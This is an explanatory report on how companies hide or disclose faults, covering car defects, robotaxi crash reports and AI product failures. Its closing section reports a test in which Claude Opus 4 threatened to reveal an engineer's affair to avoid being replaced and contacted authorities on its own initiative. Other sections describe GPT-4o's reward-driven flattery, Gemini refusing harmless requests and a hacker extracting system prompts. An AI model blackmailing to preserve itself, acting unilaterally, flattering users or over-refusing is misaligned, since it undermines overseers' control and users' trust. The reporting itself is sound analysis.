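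Amir and his co-authors also found that companies that withheld attacks had fewer analysts watching them, and had reported more weaknesses in their accounting controls, than companies that disclosed them. Only 9% of the companies that withheld attacks were in high-tech industries, against 22% of those that disclosed. The paper treats being in a high-tech industry as a sign of greater lawsuit risk, which would mean that liability encourages disclosure, but it accepts that high-tech companies may simply find and repair breaches faster. It also notes that lawsuits follow almost every breach that becomes public, whoever reveals it, so a company that keeps a breach hidden avoids them.

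In a later paper, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant trading by company insiders before withheld attacks became public. Insiders who trade on an attack know about it and expect it to move the share price, so some people at those companies understood its importance. Insiders were less likely to trade this way where state law clearly required the company to report the attack.

### Four ways to manage damaging information

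Withholding a known fault is only one way to keep risks out of view. Ezell and Bucknall's *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* uses the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to identify four kinds of practice. It argues that AI developers could use all four, because they often control how evidence about their models is produced and who sees it, and may gain from preventing, hiding or distorting that evidence.

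- **Generating information.** A company influences what research happens and how. Tobacco companies paid for research into causes of lung disease other than smoking. An AI developer could choose not to test for a danger, or test for it with little effort.
- **Making information visible.** A company controls who sees the results, inside and outside the firm. GM's removal of the word "stall" is an example. A developer could publish a summary of its safety tests and leave out the ones its model failed.
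- **Shaping its credibility.** A company influences whether people trust the evidence. A developer could dismiss an outside test because the tester had used an old version of the model, while refusing access to the new one.
- **Acknowledging risks.** A company avoids recognising a danger even when the evidence is available, as GM did when it classed stalls as an inconvenience. A developer could attribute every harmful answer to misuse by the customer.

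A duty to report known faults would address visibility but not the other three practices in the classification. The industries Ezell and Bucknall draw on include some of the worst offenders on record, so the history of those industries shows what developers could do but is poor evidence of how often they do it.

Their seven groups of remedies include outside risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and compulsory experiments. Two others conflict. Limiting confidentiality would make more evidence public, while expanding legal privileges would keep more documents out of court but could make companies more willing to investigate themselves.

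### Slow harm, few witnesses and thin records

In the two car cases, years passed between the fault and the harm that exposed it. GM began selling cars with its faulty switch in 2002, the first death its admissions describe came in 2004, and the recall came in 2014. Takata began falsifying data in 2000, and carmakers began recalling cars in 2008. Each year the companies stayed silent, more faulty parts went on the road and the fault became harder to admit. GM could once have fixed its switch for under a dollar a car, but the recall cost $1.7 billion. Harm from stolen data can also be slow to expose a company, because victims can seldom trace it to a particular one. Companies can hide failures without a long delay, too. Within hours of a 2023 crash, the robotaxi company Cruise gave an account that left out a crucial detail.

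Few outsiders could check any of these products. Carmakers relied on Takata's own tests, and only Google could see the flaw in Google+. GM's case was unusual because its old switches survived in salvage yards, so an expert could take one apart and compare it with a new one. When an AI developer replaces a faulty model on its own servers, outsiders have no old version to examine.

Fear of lawsuits also affected what people wrote down. Some GM employees took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want any, according to Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*. Investigators never found such an order, but employees had passed the idea on to one another for years. GM did give written guidance on vocabulary, according to ABA Journal's *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency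 at GM?*, replacing "problem" with "issue, condition, matter" and "defect" with "does not perform to design". *INDRA* (2026), a paper on searching the tobacco industry's archives, records that the industry's lawyers went further and ran "caution in writing" seminars.

Such habits make it hard to tell hiding a fault from not knowing about it. A committee that keeps no notes can't pass on what it learned, and an engineer who reads that a switch "does not perform to design" has little reason to suspect a problem with the airbags. Liability may therefore have done more harm at GM by making the company ignorant than by making it secretive.

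Google's experience is likely to strengthen the habit. Its staff wrote their reasons in a memo, which became central evidence in the lawsuit that cost Alphabet $350 million. A cautious lawyer could conclude that the staff should not have written it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI, recommends that governments clarify liability and make voluntary reporting easier, as aviation does by protecting people who report their own errors. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* suggests that legal uncertainty may be part of the reason OpenAI did not report one of its 2026 incidents to European regulators.

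## What do robotaxi accidents show about hiding and reporting?

Hardly anyone outside GM or Google could inspect the faults those companies kept quiet about. Robotaxis crash on public streets, in front of witnesses and the cars' own cameras, so outsiders can more easily compare what happened with what the company reported. The American operators also sell much the same service under the same regulators, and federal rules have required them to report crashes since 2021. Cruise, which GM owned, left the worst detail of a 2023 accident out of its account and no longer runs robotaxis. Alphabet's Waymo publishes its crash record and gives more than half a million rides a week. This contrast suggests that openness is good for business, but the two companies differed in too many other ways to prove it.

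### What companies must report

NHTSA issued its crash-reporting order in 2021 and has amended it three times. The order binds about 100 named companies and covers both automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, which do all the driving, and driver assistance, which steers and controls the speed while a human must watch the road. A company must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand. A news story or a customer's complaint counts as notice, so the company can't wait until it has confirmed the facts. The table gives the deadlines in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025).

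| What happened | Robotaxi | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian or cyclist struck | Five days | Five days |
| A vehicle needed towing | Five days | No report |
| Damage probably above $1,000 | Middle of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the car hit something or no other vehicle was involved | Middle of the next month | No report |
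| No physical contact | No report | No report |

No incident rule for general-purpose AI covers failures as minor as a dented bumper. NHTSA's crash-reporting order was once stricter, though. Until June 2025, companies had to report a serious crash within a day and file updates after ten and thirty days, even if they had nothing to add. They now update a report only when they receive materially new information. NHTSA decided in May 2026 to keep this version and plans to make it a permanent regulation, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026).

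Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the driving software, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative of the crash. NHTSA still receives all three, but the public sees only a redaction mark. The narrative matters most because the other fields record that a crash happened and how bad it was, but little about why. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* argues that companies should rarely, if ever, be able to withhold the details of a crash on a public road.

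Consumer Reports also objected that the duty to report begins only when a company hears of a crash. Ford collected data from cars using its driver assistance, but had not set up the system to send crash data. It learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from social media two weeks later. Ford may never have thought of using the data this way, but the rule favours companies that know less. NHTSA warns that a maker whose cars send back detailed data may report more crashes than one that waits for customers to call.

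### Cruise's account of the crash

On 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the light when a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision and pulled the car over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Much of the evidence on the company's reaction comes from a report published by Cruise (2024). Cruise and GM had hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and its lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. The first news stories blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan. Cruise had a 14-second video that showed otherwise, and its executives spent the night trying to correct the story. One wrote that they were "under siege". They showed reporters a clip that ended just before the robotaxi hit the woman.

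At 3:45 the next morning, an engineering director told colleagues that the car had moved after the collision. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise's first meetings with officials that day. Staff planned to play a full 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". They met with the mayor's office, NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars. A poor internet connection probably kept officials in all three meetings from seeing the whole video clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. City police, fire and transport officials saw the video clearly that afternoon and asked about the dragging.

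At 1:40pm, Cruise sent NHTSA the full video, which showed the dragging. About an hour later it filed the written report that the federal order required, which described the collision but not the dragging. A paralegal who said he didn't know about the dragging had drafted the report. A senior lawyer who had discussed the dragging that morning was among the people who had to approve it, but no one brought up the dragging.

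For the ten-day update, the paralegal asked colleagues for any news. One, thinking of the woman's medical condition, said there was none, and the paralegal told NHTSA there was nothing to add. Cruise included the dragging in its third report, on 3 November, after GM pressed it to.

The DMV had already suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on 24 October, saying it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise stopped driverless service everywhere and recalled 950 cars to change the software. Its chief executive and another co-founder resigned, and it cut 900 jobs, about a quarter of its staff (SiliconANGLE, 2024). In December 2024 GM announced it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis, on which it had spent more than $10 billion.

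The 2025 amendment would have made an omission like this easier to leave uncorrected. Cruise had known about the dragging since the first morning, so it arguably had no new information that would have required an update. The amended order does ask companies to correct errors once they notice them. But the old thirty-day deadline led Cruise's chief legal officer, who had not reviewed the first two reports, to look at the report again and insist on adding the dragging. The suspension probably also made Cruise take the report more seriously.

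### Did Cruise mean to hide it?

Quinn Emanuel found the evidence did not establish that anyone at Cruise had intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgment, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but included none of GM's.

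Ten months later, Cruise admitted in a deal with federal prosecutors that it had given NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The admission is a reason to treat the law firm's conclusion with caution, though the two don't flatly contradict each other. The criminal charge concerned the written report, whereas Cruise had publicised the law firm's finding mainly to defend its oral briefings. Companies also sometimes admit things to avoid a trial.

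Cruise didn't act like a company weighing the damage from honesty against the chance of exposure, because the dragging had almost no chance of staying hidden. NHTSA had the video, city officials had watched it, and rescuers had freed the woman from under the car. *Forbes* published the story four days after the crash.

Reputational pressure seems to have worked more crudely. Executives were so intent on proving that the Nissan had caused the accident that they gave officials the same partial story they had given the press. They also saw regulators as a threat to the company's reputation. Before a call with NHTSA on 13 October, staff prepared talking points that described the agency's investigations as "reputationally harmful, particularly in a nascent industry". Executives who think this way can make decisions about disclosure that no sensible estimate of the odds would support.

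### Punished for the crash or for the account?

All the fines were for how Cruise reported the crash. Cruise paid $112,500 to settle with the California Public Utilities Commission, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. It also paid $500,000 in the criminal case and $1.5 million to NHTSA for incomplete reports. As part of the NHTSA settlement, Cruise checked its earlier crash reports and added missing details about the driving system's role to four of them. So the October 2023 omission was not the only one, though it was probably the worst.

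But $2.1 million is very little beside the cost of losing the permit, and the DMV had two reasons for suspending it. Chapman's *NHTSA: Cruise to pay $1.5M penalty* (2024) reported that the DMV accused Cruise of withholding information about the dragging and also judged its cars a danger to the public. The DMV let Cruise keep operating for three weeks after the crash and suspended the permit soon after obtaining the full video. The video was new evidence both that the car had behaved dangerously and that Cruise had left this out, so the timing doesn't show which reason mattered more.

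Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound". That may be right, but Cruise and GM had asked the firm to study communications with officials, not the safety of the cars, so it was likely to blame the communications.

GM's exit is even harder to attribute to the incomplete account. The company cited growing competition and the time and money needed to build the business. Ford and Volkswagen had closed their self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022 without any comparable scandal. Cruise probably lost its lead over most rivals and some of GM's patience because of the omission, but no one knows whether it would otherwise have survived.

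### Waymo's record

Waymo has published safety comparisons since 2020. In the latest, which covers more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo reports that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to a November 2026 Fortune article. Waymo did the analysis itself, dividing its crashes by the miles its cars had driven and comparing that rate with an estimated rate for people driving on similar roads in the same cities.

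Outsiders can check the crashes against the federal reports, but those reports don't include mileage, and NHTSA says it didn't design them for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. Estimating the human crash rate also takes some judgment, because people don't tell the police about every crash. Researchers have to add an estimate of the missing ones, and a higher estimate makes human drivers look worse.

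This is unlikely to overturn the result. If human drivers have 100 injury crashes over some distance, Waymo's figure implies that its cars would have 18. Even if the true human number were only 50, Waymo's cars would still have 64% fewer. Researchers at the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, reached a similar conclusion in 2024 from insurance claims, which the other people in a crash have a strong incentive to file.

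Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued for years that driverless fleets had covered too few miles for anyone to know how often they kill people. Roughly 1.2 people die on American roads per 100 million miles driven. At that rate, we would expect about three deaths if ordinary drivers covered the distance Waymo has driven, and a number that small can easily double or halve by chance.

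An excellent average safety record can also hide a particular fault. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on Highway 101, south of San Francisco. Another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. From 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that the DMV had found "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite the company's attempts to correct them.

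Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had involved no collisions or injuries, which also means the federal order did not require the company to report them. NHTSA has declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies. The public learned of the patrol-car incident from another driver's video.

Waymo then went further than California had demanded and stopped freeway rides in its other markets to "evaluate our performance". Potter noted in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second halt to freeway rides in California that year. The pause was public and probably made passengers safer temporarily, but the first halt had evidently not solved the problem.

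Waymo's recalls show a similar mixture. It issued its first in 2024, after two of its cars hit the same towed pickup truck within minutes of each other. In late 2025 it recalled its fleet because its cars had been passing stopped school buses. A software update was meant to stop this, but a school district in Austin had recorded further violations after it. By the end of November 2026 Waymo had issued two more recalls on a single day, one of them before it had a fix, according to Carscoops. Announcing a fault before repairing it is unusual, though carmakers have little legal choice once they have identified a safety defect.

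### What the contrast proves

Waymo had less to hide than Cruise. According to the unravelling argument, the company with the best safety record will publish it to win over customers and regulators. Publishing a good average therefore reveals little about how a company would report its worst accident, and Waymo has not faced a test quite like Cruise's.

Waymo has also guarded information when that suited it. In 2022 it sued the DMV to keep parts of its permit application secret, including how its cars handle emergencies and how it analyses crashes, and a judge sided with the company. Waymo said rivals could use the information, which may well be true, but companies can nearly always say this about their safety records.

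Waymo and Cruise also differed in funding and management. Alphabet could afford to let Waymo expand slowly, while Cruise was planning to expand to new cities in America, Japan and Dubai and needed GM to keep funding it. Cruise left its federal reports largely to a paralegal, who could file an update without a lawyer reading it. A company run like that would probably have trouble with both safety and disclosure, so one need not have caused the other.

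The DMV took away Cruise's whole driverless permit but barred Waymo only from freeways, leaving its city service running. The DMV may have been more lenient with Waymo because Waymo disclosed more. But the Cruise crash badly injured a woman and Waymo's construction-zone incidents hurt nobody, which alone would justify much of the difference in treatment.

### Tesla's redactions

Tesla makes heavy use of the right to confidentiality. It sells driver assistance and also runs a fleet of about 1,000 robotaxis. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that in two fatal crashes in 2026, Teslas with driver assistance on were stationary in live traffic lanes, and that Tesla redacted the explanation. Another Tesla crossed the median of a New Jersey highway and killed a man. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert,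 2026) found that federal data showed the system had been on, but that Tesla had again withheld the details.

A reader of the public file can count such crashes but can't tell whether the software stopped the car for no reason, the driver intervened or something broke. NHTSA can, because it receives the full text. Tesla's conduct therefore differs from that of Cruise, whose written report to the regulator left out the dragging. Redaction mainly keeps information from customers, journalists, researchers and rivals, which weakens the pressure they could put on Tesla but leaves the regulator's power intact.

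The public can read some of Tesla's robotaxi reports. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, described one about a collision while a remote operator was involved. In another, from Dallas in September 2026, a robotaxi drove over a pothole at about 29 miles an hour and a passenger later claimed to have sought medical care. If Tesla can publish these accounts without giving away its technology, it is harder to see why it must keep every explanation of a fatal driver-assistance crash secret. Lawsuits over those crashes may be part of the reason, although Tesla's critics can't prove that from the outside.

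Tesla answered 21 questions from NHTSA about whether the Cybercab, its purpose-built robotaxi, met federal safety standards. The public version of its answers contained no information, as Rivers (2026) reported in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*. In October 2026 the agency also began considering a petition that accused Tesla's robotaxis of speeding in school zones. The petitioner's evidence was three video links, because speeding past a school without hitting anyone doesn't result in a federal crash report.

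## How have AI companies changed products after public criticism?

Chatbots, photo apps and face-analysis software have had no equivalent of robotaxi crash reports, so the public has mostly learned of their faults by using them. In the best-known cases, companies nearly always changed something after an outcry. They fixed the cause mainly when outsiders could measure the fault and measure it again later. Otherwise, they tended to block the embarrassing output or withdraw the product.

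Blocking an output can look like a repair from outside the company. A photo app that never uses a certain label avoids misapplying it but also misses the photos where it belongs. Testers can distinguish a block from a repair by checking whether the right answers have returned as well as whether the wrong ones have stopped. Whether the company announced and explained the change is a separate question.

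### The face-analysis audits

In 2017 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted by gender and skin type. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) reported that the programs misjudged at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women. The pattern was the same for South Africa alone, where the pictures were good and the members' skin types varied widely, which suggests that the poorer quality of portraits from some African parliaments does not explain the gap.

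The researchers borrowed their publication method from computer security. In December 2017 they sent the paper, with all company names removed, to the three companies, Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese firm Megvii. The companies had about seven weeks to react before *The New York Times* reported the results and named them.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 on new versions of the three programs and on programs from two more companies. The table shows the share of faces each program got wrong.

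| Company | Named in the first audit | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

Raji and Buolamwini concluded that naming companies in the audit had worked much better than leaving them out. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, which weakens the comparison because they may also have improved from a worse starting point. The timing of the updates is better evidence that the audit had an effect. IBM released its new version 66 days after receiving the draft, the day before the researchers formally presented the paper, and both IBM and Microsoft cited the study when they announced their updates. Naming several competitors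 at once probably helped, since none of them wanted to be the only one that hadn't responded.

Microsoft and Megvii seem to have improved their programs, at least at gender classification. The auditors did not share their photographs with the companies until after the second test, so the companies could not have trained their programs on them. A company could still have collected similar portraits from parliamentary websites, which Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge might make the programs look better than they were.

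IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on a copy of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini found 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its program was at least 99% confident. Both figures may be correct, but a customer who acted on every answer would have seen the higher error rate.

Amazon disputed the results, saying that the researchers had used an outdated version of its software and that guessing gender was a different task from matching faces. *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019), submitted to Congress, describes "corporate hostility" towards researchers who publish such findings. Amazon had a point about the two tasks, but the industry's face-matching programs had racial disparities too. When the US government's standards agency tested 189 of them in 2019, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than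 for white ones, depending on the program.

Later tests suggest that the repairs worked less well on new faces. Jaiswal, Ganai and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Global North Stereotype*, collected 6,579 photographs of cricketers from eight countries. Megvii's program misjudged the gender of about 10% of the women from Australia, New Zealand, England and South Africa, but 39% of those from India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and the West Indies. Amazon's program misjudged 18% of the second group and Microsoft's 12%, while all three got about 99% of the men right. These rates suggest that Megvii's program had learned to handle the kind of picture that the first auditors used, which was the parliamentary portrait. They don't show that the program got worse, because the cricketers' photographs differ from those portraits.

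By the time that study appeared, two of the companies in the first audit had withdrawn their products. Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020) reported that IBM had told Congress it no longer sold general-purpose face recognition or analysis, and opposed its use for mass surveillance and racial profiling. IBM announced this during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, more than two years after the audit. Microsoft stopped offering gender, age and emotion detection to new customers in June 2022 and to existing ones a year later. It said others could use these features to stereotype people or deny them services, but kept them for a few purposes, such as an app for blind people. The program Microsoft withdrew had done best in the 2018 retest. Improving its accuracy had addressed the auditors' criticism, but not the objection that companies shouldn't sell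 such a tool to just anyone.

Companies withdrew less completely from face matching, a separate product. Wilding reported in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* that IBM signed a $69.8 million contract in 2023 to build a British government system that will match faces against a database. IBM said the system was neither general-purpose face recognition nor mass surveillance. TechSpot noticed that the 2020 pledge seemed to have disappeared from IBM's website early in 2022.

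Amazon barred the police from using its face matching for a year in June 2020, and in 2021 extended the ban indefinitely without saying why. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* compared archived copies of Amazon's terms of service and found that the clause limiting the ban to criminal investigations first appeared about two weeks after the announcement.

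### Google's blocked label and paused pictures

In June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, found that the new Google Photos app had labelled pictures of him and a friend as gorillas. A Google executive apologised publicly, according to PhoneArena's *Google Photos tags dark-skinned people as gorillas, executive apologizes*. Google then stopped the app from using the label. It confirmed this in a 2018 *Wired* article, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, and said it had also blocked "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey".

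Google Photos was still blocking the gorilla label in 2023. PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023) describes a test with 44 pictures that The New York Times reported in *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023). Searches for cats and kangaroos worked, but a search for gorillas found nothing. Google told the newspaper that the label's usefulness did not outweigh the risk of harm.

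Google's choice to use a block is easier to understand given how hard it would have been to show that retraining had worked. A tester who finds no mistakes in n photographs can be 95% sure that the true error rate is below about 3/n. To show that a retrained app mislabelled fewer than one in a million photographs of Black people, Google would therefore have needed to test about three million of them without a single mistake. Even at that rate, an app that sorted a billion such photographs would make the same insulting mistake about a thousand times. Few people need to search for gorillas, so a block took away almost nothing that users needed. Far fewer photographs were needed in the face-analysis audit, where about 270 of darker-skinned women were enough to reveal a high error rate because IBM's program got about 94 of them wrong.

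Google says it has since rebuilt Google Photos search around its Gemini models. No published test seems to show whether searching for "gorilla" works now. The app still blocks some words. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) found that people could not search their own photos for cannabis, even where the drug is legal.

In February 2024, users asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, for pictures of German soldiers in 1943 and got Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. On 22 February, Google paused Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained that Google had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense. He said the model had also become so cautious that it refused harmless requests.

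After Google withdrew its feature for generating pictures of people, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expected it back within weeks, but it took six months. In August 2024 Google began restoring the feature with a new image model, at first for paying customers, and still blocked realistic pictures of identifiable people or of children. Google told the public about each step and appears to have repaired the feature. But it appears to have published no error rates from before and after, so the evidence for the repair is largely Google's own account.

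The fault was also harder to define than a wrong guess about gender. A Black Nazi soldier was plainly a mistake, but people disagree about who should appear in a picture of "a doctor". Google had been trying to avoid the opposite fault, in which image generators draw mostly white people or men when the request doesn't specify. Researchers were still measuring that bias two years later. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), for instance, tests image generators from Google and OpenAI for gender and skin-tone bias.

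### ChatGPT's flattering update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon posted examples of the model's absurd praise. Late on 27 April OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives in every conversation. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had fallen short and promised changes to training. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called this statement "relatively thin". He was much happier with OpenAI's second statement, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which he compared to a good engineering report after an outage.

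OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the models to produce more answers that score well. The score combines several signals, including whether an answer is correct and whether it is safe. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

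For example, suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total and user approval for the rest, the frank answer wins by 0.72 to 0.66. If the main signal counts for only 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.64, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

OpenAI's tests missed the new version's flattery. The model did well on automatic tests, but none of them measured flattery. In a small trial, users liked the new version. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the other results were positive. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery before. The former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave has a section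 against flattery.

The users who liked the flattery in the trial were also the customers whose goodwill OpenAI stood to lose. Those customers might have rewarded the fault if they had judged the model only from their own conversations, but they turned against it once people compared answers in public.

OpenAI fixed the immediate problem by withdrawing the update, and it explained the withdrawal and the problem's likely cause. It had not announced the update beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle, and it admitted that its release notes had said too little. It promised to announce even subtle updates, list their known limitations and hold back launches over problems with a model's behaviour. When it later removed automatic model switching for free users, it announced the change only in the release notes, which technically met the first promise.

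In August 2025 OpenAI reported that its next main model, GPT-5, gave flattering replies in less than 6% of tests designed to provoke them, down from 14.5% before. This is the company's own measure, but it suggests progress on the cause of the flattery. Pressure from customers, however, worked against the safer product. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o at the same time, many users protested that they missed its warmth, and the company brought it back for paying customers within days.

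### Grok's old instructions

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on the social network X. In May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated replies. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt and started publishing the prompt so that anyone could check it.

Two months later, on 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler in replies on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and switched off the replies that afternoon. Because the prompt was now public, reporters could see that xAI had recently told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated, and had since removed that instruction.

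On 12 July xAI apologised and gave a different cause. It said an update to separate code had reactivated old instructions telling Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not to fear offending people. The instructions had been active for 16 hours. xAI said it had deleted them and rebuilt that part of the system.

Deleting an instruction is one of the easiest repairs a company can make, and it removes the cause if the company has identified it correctly. Outsiders could not verify that xAI had. Publishing the prompt had helped them spot one change within hours, but xAI said the harmful instructions reached Grok by another route.

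### Wrong answers about voting

In October 2026, shortly before the American midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots on practical questions about voting. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reported that 14% of the answers were wrong or out of date. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, got about one in three wrong, Microsoft's Copilot one in four, and ChatGPT one in ten.

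Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been off because part of the test ran through the interface it sells to programmers. The objection is reasonable in principle, since companies often add instructions and web search to the version the public uses. But the nonprofit says it got similar results on Claude's website, so the choice of interface explains little. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. The improvement may be real, but only a second test by outsiders could confirm it.

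In early 2024, election officials and other experts convened by the AI Democracy Projects rated about half of the answers from five AI models inaccurate. Meta objected, much as Anthropic did in 2026, that the testers had not used the version its customers see. The drop from about half to 14% probably reflects some real improvement, but the two groups asked different questions of different products. In 2024 Google had Gemini decline many election questions, which prevented wrong answers but also withheld correct polling dates.

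### Which faults get a repair

| Case | Did the company repair the cause? | Did it block or withdraw anything? | Did it announce and explain the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face analysis, 2018 | Largely at Microsoft and Megvii, about half at IBM | IBM and Microsoft withdrew the feature years later | Yes at IBM and Microsoft |
| Google Photos, 2015 | No sign of it by 2023 | Blocked the label for at least eight years | Apologised at once, confirmed the wider block in 2018 |
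| Gemini pictures, 2024 | Probably | Paused pictures of people for six months | Yes |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | Partly, in later models | Withdrew the update within days | Yes, but had not announced the update |
| Grok, 2025 | Probably | Switched off replies briefly | Yes, after four days |
| Voting answers, 2026 | Microsoft says it improved them | Neither reply mentioned it | Only in reply to criticism |

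The fault in the face-analysis programs was visible in the results, consistent, and easy to test for. Those conditions probably matter more than public anger in whether a company fixes a fault. Anger over Google Photos was at least as great, but Google would have struggled to prove that a rare and humiliating mistake would never recur, so it blocked the label "gorilla".

Withdrawal is attractive when a recent change caused the problem, because the company can return to a version that worked. OpenAI could do this in a day, but Google could not do it with the gorilla label because the app had the fault from the start. Wrong answers about voting should get real repairs, because a tester can ask the same questions every month and check the answers against official websites. They are also hard to fix, because the correct answers differ between states and change before each election.

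These six cases all became public, and most became famous. Companies may fix many lesser faults that nobody outside noticed, or leave them alone. The companies' own research provides little information about such faults. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that only 4% of the safety and reliability papers from five leading AI companies dealt with high-stakes matters in actual use, such as medical advice, misinformation and persuasion.

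### Models that change without notice

Raji and Buolamwini could measure the fixes in 2018 because they had results from 2017 for comparison. Such comparisons are harder with chatbots because a company can change the model without changing its name. OpenAI, for example, made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year.

In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou found that GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether numbers were prime fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. Other researchers argued that how the model answered had changed more than its ability, which is hard to settle without access to its training.

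Programmers can often buy access to a dated version of a model that stays fixed until the company retires it. This helps testers, but the public mostly uses the apps, where the instructions and safeguards may differ and change at any time. The dispute over Claude's voting answers was about this difference. A company could also correct only its answers to the questions a critic had published, so testers need to keep some questions private, as the face-analysis auditors did with their photographs.

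After OpenAI withdrew the update that made its model flatter users, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked the model into revealing its system prompts from before and after the withdrawal, according to Fortune. Comparing the prompts showed which instructions OpenAI had changed, but could not have revealed the new training signal, which the public learned about only because OpenAI chose to describe it.

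## Have AI developers reported their own models' misbehaviour?

The public could see ChatGPT's flattery and Gemini's images of Black Nazi soldiers, but it learns what a model does in training or private tests only if the developer, a victim or an outside tester reports it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published a good deal about their models' misbehaviour. Most of it came after a victim, a rival or a journalist had drawn attention to the problem, but a few reports described failures that outsiders would probably never have found.

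### The blackmail test

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a 120-page safety report, or system card. In one test, staff placed the model in an invented company and gave it emails showing that a newer system was about to replace it and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. When testers prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences, it frequently threatened to reveal the affair if the company shut it down. In another test, it alerted the authorities that somebody was using it unethically.

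Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, described the reaction to Anthropic's disclosure. News outlets ran headlines saying the model "will scheme", and some people on social media said the results would make users distrust both the model and Anthropic. Goldman praised the company's openness but worried that the backlash would lead other companies to publish less.

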